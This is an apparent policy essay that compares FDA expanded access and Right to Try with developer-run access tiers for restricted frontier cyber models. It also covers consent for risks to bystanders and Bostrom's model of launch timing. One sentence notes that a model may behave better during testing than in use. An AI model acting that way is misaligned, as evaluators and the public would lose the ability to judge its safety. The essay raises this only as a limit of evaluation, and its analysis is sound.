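A regulator would score each system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record. Each score points to a tier, and the system goes into the highest tier that any of them indicates:

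*T* = max(*T*<sub>capability</sub>, *T*<sub>autonomy</sub>, *T*<sub>domain</sub>, *T*<sub>use and safety</sub>)

Taking the maximum prevents a good score in one respect from offsetting a dangerous one in another. A coding agent with middle-tier test results could still be placed in the top tier if it works for long periods with authority to act on its own. A developer can't get a powerful system into the lowest tier by calling it educational.

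Toh and Jain want national AI safety institutes or a standards body to run the access tiers, which companies now run themselves. That would put a public body in roughly the FDA's position. They admit that restricting frontier systems concentrates capability in fewer hands, and that some developers will publish their models' weights anyway.

### A hospital asks for a cyber model

Suppose a hospital's security team suspects that an intruder could get from the visitors' wifi to the server that holds patients' scans. A public model's analysis suggests that this may be possible, but the model's safeguards block the attack code that would settle the question. The team asks for a version without those safeguards. The FDA's three findings for expanded access offer a way to evaluate the request.

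**Need without an alternative.** The hospital might be able to get its answer another way, such as by hiring human testers or buying a security product that runs a restricted model in the background. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products like this, which give the customer a suggested patch or an alert but don't let the customer instruct the model. The company considers that much less risky than direct access.

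Current programmes require applicants to address only some alternatives, if any. An applicant for Anthropic's Specialized Access must explain what it can't do with Red Team Access, another Anthropic tier, but doesn't have to address whether human testers could do the work. A hospital applying for Defense Access, which covers checking whether a flaw is real, only has to describe its work.

If the hospital wanted a full mock attack on its network, it would need Red Team Access. An in-house team must show that the hospital has an established security programme, for instance with a recognised certificate or a year-old scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and must give evidence of its testers' skill. A rural hospital that can't afford outside testers has a stronger case for needing access than a city hospital with a large security staff, but it is less likely to have this evidence.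 Anthropic has a reason to ask for it, since an inexperienced tester could crash a server that the wards depend on.

The benefit is that the team might close the security hole before criminals find it. The risks are that an employee could misuse the model, a thief could steal a login, or the test itself could interrupt care. The companies address these risks thoroughly. For Red Team Access, Anthropic requires background checks, phishing-resistant logins, and confirmation that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. In every tier, it bans attacks that cause physical damage or knock services offline.

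The main difference from expanded access is who decides. A drug request goes through the FDA and an ethics board, neither of which sells the drug, while at the two lower tiers of AI access the company that sells the model decides alone. This may be quicker for routine requests, since Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. But two days is a long time for a hospital already under attack, and the FDA can authorise emergency treatment by telephone.

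The FDA doesn't allow expanded access that would interfere with clinical trials. Neither company lists a similar rule among its criteria for approval. Under such a rule, an AI company would consider whether early access makes it harder to find out if the model is safe enough for everyone.

The worry that expanded access would stop patients from joining trials hardly applies to AI, because a hospital can use a model while evaluators test it. Profit from restricted sales is a more plausible problem. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2 to vetted users from $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output (a token is a fragment of text), whereas a drug company may charge a Right to Try patient no more than its direct costs. If restricted sales become profitable enough, a developer has less reason to finish the safeguards and tests needed for general release. Gonsalves makes a similar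 argument about early drug approval. I don't expect the effect to be large while the public market is so much bigger, and Anthropic did build safeguards so that it could sell Fable widely.

Early access could also produce evidence that nobody collects. Under the parallel track draft, a safety board would compare results from patients inside and outside the trials. Anthropic, by contrast, retains data mainly to catch misuse. A rule closer to the approach for drugs would require the hospital to report how many suspected flaws the AI model confirmed, how often the model was wrong and whether any test caused an outage, and would require the developer to publish the totals. The June order comes closest to linking access with testing, because it lets the government examine a model before trusted partners receive it. But the arrangement is voluntary, and the partners' access doesn't depend on the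 results.

### The head start and who gets it

The companies argue that attackers will eventually have similar models, so selected defenders should get them first and use the interval to repair their software. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) makes the same case as Anthropic, and argues that trusted defenders everywhere should have these tools before attackers use AI at scale. This is a good argument if the repairs happen in time, but one company can't control how much time there is. OpenAI soon had a cyber model that CSIS judged similar to Mythos, although OpenAI restricted access to that one as well.

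Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June, the project's roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. That figure doesn't show how many have been fixed, and a head start helps little if a flaw is still open when attackers catch up.

Volunteers maintain much of the affected open-source software. In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund to help secure it, on top of $4 million in earlier donations. The new fund provides credits for using Claude, which can help write patches, but the credits don't pay volunteers for reviewing them.

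The choice of partners can be criticised for favouring large firms. Glasswing's launch list included several of the world's biggest technology companies and a major bank, and OpenAI's Special Access Program for biology requires an existing contract. A reasonable defence of the launch list is that when Microsoft or Apple repairs an operating system, everyone who uses it is safer, including hospitals. OpenAI explicitly considers this kind of benefit when it assesses an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Under expanded access, by contrast, a doctor does not have to show that treating one patient will help others.

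Repairing an operating system won't fix a badly configured hospital network, though. Defense Access and products that return only results should reach more of the smaller organisations that Glasswing at first left out. The White House order also directs officials to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, obtain security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". But it creates no enforceable right to them, so a hospital that a developer turns down is in much the same position as a patient whose request a drug company has refused.

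## Where the comparison between drugs and AI holds and where it fails

Expanded access and Right to Try hardly have to deal with third-party risk, meaning harm to people who neither chose to use a product nor agreed to its use. If an experimental drug goes wrong, the patient who took it suffers. But if a hospital gets access to a restricted cyber model, a thief could steal its login and use the model to attack a power company, harming people who had no part in the hospital's request.

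### Why consent covers the patient and not the bystander

Suppose a patient has a 5 per cent chance of surviving the year, and an experimental drug would raise it to 10 per cent. Taking the drug is reasonable, even though it will probably fail and may make the patient's last weeks worse. A healthy person with a 99 per cent chance of surviving the year would give up most of that chance by accepting the same 10 per cent.

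But better odds aren't enough to justify treatment. A doctor may not force the drug on a patient even if it doubles the chance of survival, because the patient may prefer a quiet month at home. Consent matters because the patient bears the loss and knows best what the remaining time is worth. By consenting, a patient can waive their own claim to protection from the drug's dangers, but not anyone else's.

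Governments let people impose risks on strangers without asking each of them, as drivers and power stations do. They justify this by keeping the risks small, setting standards, making those who cause harm pay for it, and answering to voters. Right to Try has little of this, because it leaves the decision to the patient, doctor and manufacturer. That approach works for an AI product whose failures harm only its user. A dying patient who wanted to follow the advice of an untested diagnostic program, for example, would be much like a Right to Try patient. But the approach doesn't work for a model that could help someone attack a water supply, because the people at risk would have no part in the decision.

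*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the risk from frontier models as potentially "highly diffusive and contagious" and concludes that countries would need to match their rules far more closely for AI than for drugs. Banning a dangerous drug protects most of a country's own patients, but a country that blocks a dangerous model can still be attacked by someone using it abroad.

The two Harvard researchers also doubt that FDA-style approval would suit today's frontier AI. The FDA regulates a molecule, which is the same for every patient. Developers and customers can train a model further or connect it to new tools, and either change may alter its risks, so it's unclear when a modified model becomes a new product that needs its own approval. These changes also make evidence about a model harder to combine, whereas the FDA can combine evidence from thousands of patients because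 they all took the same drug. And while a drug that fails its trials is harmless if nobody takes it, a thief can copy an unreleased model, so a regulator might have to step in before the developer has finished training it.

The other difficulty is the "unknown unknowns" that Lyons described. Researchers can estimate how often a drug damages the liver, but they may not be able to make similar estimates for the harms of frontier AI. Testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than it does in use.

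A patient can knowingly accept an unknown risk, as people do when they take a drug straight after phase 1. But if a government wants to expose bystanders to a risk because the risk is small, it needs some idea of how small. Carpenter and Ezell don't treat the obstacles to an FDA for AI as permanent. Drug approval took most of a century to develop. It started with a 1906 law that let federal officials act against most drugs only after the drugs were on sale.

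### The reply that everyone is a patient

The best answer to these objections is that the bystanders are going to die too. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient considering surgery. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book against superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and he replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because ageing and disease will kill everyone now alive. On this view, a healthy 30-year-old differs from a terminal patient only in having longer to live.

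The mathematics holds up, but it gives different people different answers. In Bostrom's simplest model of timing, the wait that maximises a person's life expectancy is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

Here *p* is the chance that launching superintelligence today would kill everyone, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. The yearly risk of dying from other causes is *m*<sub>0</sub> before a successful launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> after it, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the result is negative, the person should want to launch at once.

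Bostrom does his calculation for an average person with 40 years left to live. The table applies the same formula to other people, assuming that safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year and that a successful launch would give people a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

| Years left without superintelligence | Best wait if the starting risk is 20% | Best wait if the starting risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|
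| 5 | None | None |
| 40 | 8 months | 9 years |
| 60 | 4 years | 13 years |

A heart patient can choose a date for an operation without choosing one for anybody else, but superintelligence would launch on one date for everyone. Someone with five years left to live should want it launched immediately, even at a 50 per cent risk of killing everyone, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait 13 years. Bostrom accepts that these interests conflict, and writes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier date.

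Being in a patient's position gives someone a reason to consent but doesn't replace consent. A surgeon still needs a signature from a patient who will certainly die without the operation. Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". Häggström concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. This standard is looser than medicine's, since the patients on a ward can't vote to operate on someone who hasn't consented, but it resembles how democracies authorise shared risks.

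A failed operation kills only the patient, but a failed AI launch in Bostrom's model kills the patient's family too. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom agreed that ordinary people want things his calculation leaves out, such as the world not ending. He also defended his focus on people now alive, arguing that his critics hold him to a wider standard than governments meet, since voters care relatively little even about living people in other countries. That is a fair description of politics, but the people a launch would put at risk still haven't consented to it.

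The argument is also weaker as a case against reviewing the next frontier model. The 1,400 years depend on a successful superintelligence, so delaying a coding model by six months loses only what that model would have achieved, unless the delay also postpones superintelligence. Bostrom favours moving quickly until the capability exists and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment, because researchers can learn most from the real system. When he adds safety tests to his model, the best plan is to launch early if the tests go well and wait if they go badly.

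That is closer to testing before release than to Right to Try, but it isn't an endorsement of an FDA for AI. Bostrom thinks regulators would struggle to write sensible safety criteria, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing the work towards less scrupulous developers or becoming a permanent ban. He says his analysis doesn't by itself imply any particular policy.

### Who turns patients down

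In fiscal years 2019 to 2023, the FDA authorised 17,806 of 17,964 new expanded access applications for single patients, or 99 per cent, according to its *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data*. These figures don't support the Right to Try campaign's portrayal of the agency as the obstacle between dying patients and experimental drugs. A third of the applications were emergency requests for biological products in fiscal 2020, the first year of COVID, but the rate is still almost 99 per cent without those 6,292 requests.

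The agency is less generous with larger programmes, as these totals from the same data show.

| New application, fiscal 2019–2023 | Received | Authorised | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single patient, emergency | 11,735 | 11,695 | 99.7% |
| Single patient, not an emergency | 6,229 | 6,111 | 98% |
| Intermediate group | 117 | 102 | 87% |
| Treatment programme for widespread use | 37 | 30 | 81% |

These figures leave out patients whose requests never reached the FDA because the sponsor had already said no. They also don't mean that the agency approves every request as submitted. *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* cites Alison Bateman-House, a co-chair of the NYU group on compassionate use, who says the FDA can require changes to a treatment plan before authorising it.

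Removing the FDA from the process has made little difference. Sponsors reported supplying 12 drugs under Right to Try from May 2018 to the end of 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024, a total of 21, according to the FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary*. The FDA doesn't publish the number of patients, so nobody can check President Trump's statement that the law has saved thousands of lives. In a survey of 238 community oncologists, 46 per cent had tried to use expanded access and 14 per cent had tried to use Right to Try.

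Sponsors have good reasons to decline. A large company that wants the FDA to approve its drug gains little by avoiding the agency beforehand, and Johnson & Johnson requires FDA oversight because officials may know of safety data that nobody else has. Small companies have more to lose. The law lets them charge only their direct costs, which don't include legal fees or monitoring, and one bad outcome can scare away the investors funding their trials. Supplies may also be short.

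Jeffrey Singer, a doctor at the libertarian Cato Institute who backed the 2018 law, now thinks it failed. In *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can't They Use It?* (2026), he argues that companies avoid early access partly because the FDA still controls final approval and a bad result might count against them. He proposes that independent organisations assess drugs and publish their findings, but have no power to ban a drug. The final decision would belong to "the individuals who bear the risk". Companies could then sell a drug without waiting for the FDA, which would change their incentives. This argument doesn't carry over to an AI model that endangers outsiders, because the buyer isn't the only one who bears the risk.

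Singer also makes more modest proposals in a post for the Cato Institute. He suggests standing protocols that doctors could use without negotiating each case, a single central ethics review, an FDA answer within 24 to 48 hours, and clearer protection from lawsuits. He wouldn't force companies to supply anything. Most of these ideas would save doctors time, but only the standing protocols and the protection from lawsuits would do much to address a sponsor's reasons for refusing.

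Montana has gone further by allowing companies to profit from experimental treatments. The Montana Legislature's *SB 535* (2025) set up licences for "experimental treatment centers". Geiger explains in *The Montana Experiment* that these centres may offer treatments that have passed phase 1, and that companies may profit from them. A centre must pay 2 per cent of its net annual profits into a fund that subsidises health insurance. The state's detailed rules took effect on 25 July 2026, according to the Montana Department of Public Health and Human Services' *Notice of Adoption* (2026). By September the programme had its first approved drug and was open to patients without a terminal diagnosis, as reported in MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana's new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026).

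It's too early to judge whether profit will bring in many more companies. Stephen Martin, who recruits companies for an investor, told Geiger that about 70 per cent would take part if the FDA promised not to punish them. But Martin is paid to persuade them, and a company can give a conditional yes without committing to anything. Geiger supports the experiment but concedes that a company earning money from a phase 1 drug might put off the larger trials indefinitely. About 90 per cent of drugs that enter phase 1 later fail, so many patients could pay for something that doesn't work.

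In AI, too, the developer usually decides. No law required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview from the public, so a federal right to try AI models, copied from the 2018 Act, wouldn't have made the company release it. Such a law would matter only where the government withheld a model, as it did for a time with export controls on Mythos 5. Addressing the developer's reasons for refusing would do more to get the model to a rural hospital, for instance by paying for the vetting or having a trusted security firm run the model for the hospital.

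An AI developer's reasons for granting or refusing access differ from a drug company's. The developer already charges vetted users a commercial price, and serving one more doesn't use up a scarce batch, although computing power can run short. Granting access also doesn't put a later approval decision at risk, since no regulator makes one. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies have a strong incentive to behave well in front of the FDA because they will need it to approve their future drugs. Without that pressure, an AI developer will probably grant access more readily than a drug company does. The greater danger is then that the developer will take too little account of outsiders, rather than that deserving users will go without.

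The authorisation figures show that the FDA rarely refuses a patient whose doctor and sponsor have already agreed. They don't measure how many people die while an effective drug waits for general approval, so they don't settle the larger argument about the invisible graveyard.

### What happens to the evidence

Early access might help today's patients but harm later ones if it stops researchers from finding out whether the drug works. The ddI release in 1989 became the main test of this worry. By June 1990, more than 9,000 patients were getting ddI through early access, but only about 1,000 had joined its trials, which had places for 2,600.

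Some researchers blamed early access, since a patient who could get ddI from a doctor had less reason to put up with a trial's rules, but others disagreed. The programmes' terms support the second group, because neither programme was supposed to admit anyone who could get into a trial. If doctors kept to those terms, the 9,000 could not have joined the trials, and the nine-to-one ratio mainly reflects how many people the trials excluded. But some of the missing volunteers may well have been among the 9,000 if doctors applied the terms loosely.

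The ratio isn't enough to show which of these explanations is right. That would take an estimate of how quickly the trials would have filled without early access, which is hard to make after the fact. But the damage didn't stop the FDA from approving ddI in October 1991.

The later programme for d4T was better designed. It gave every patient the drug and randomly assigned each one to one of two doses. Because the two groups were otherwise alike, doctors could attribute a difference in survival or side effects to the dose. With half of the programme's 12,551 patients on each dose, a difference between 15 and 17 per cent in the rate of a side effect would probably be too large to attribute to chance. Comparing two doses couldn't show whether d4T was better than no d4T, so the controlled trials were still necessary.

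Under Right to Try, by contrast, the FDA reports that it used patients' outcomes in reviewing none of the 21 drugs, and that no sponsor asked it to. As first proposed, the agency's reporting rule didn't require sponsors to look actively for serious side effects, according to Citeline's *Passive Adverse Event Approach Is Key Facet Of US FDA's Right-To-Try Rule*. Promises to collect evidence later are a poor substitute. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to further research.

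An AI developer could copy the d4T design by giving every approved user the model and choosing at random between two settings of its safeguards, both of which its own testers considered acceptable. Nobody would go without. Users would report confirmed flaws, errors and outages, and for each group the developer would also record:

- the exact version of the model and its safeguards, so that nobody combines results from different products;
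- how many legitimate tasks users completed, and how many the model wrongly refused;
- attempts at misuse, including any by people with stolen logins;
- damage reported by people outside the programme;
- how long users took to repair the flaws they found.

If the looser setting led to more repairs and no more misuse, the developer would have a reason to offer it more widely.

This would work for common problems but not for rare disasters. By a standard statistical rule, if *n* users have no serious incident, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*. A programme the size of the d4T one could therefore finish without a disaster even if one user in 4,200 would cause one. That rate might be tolerable for a side effect that harms one patient, but not for an attack that could harm thousands of people.

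The choice of users would also distort the results. Sicker patients made ddI look more dangerous than it was, while vetted users would make a model look safer than it would be if the public used it.
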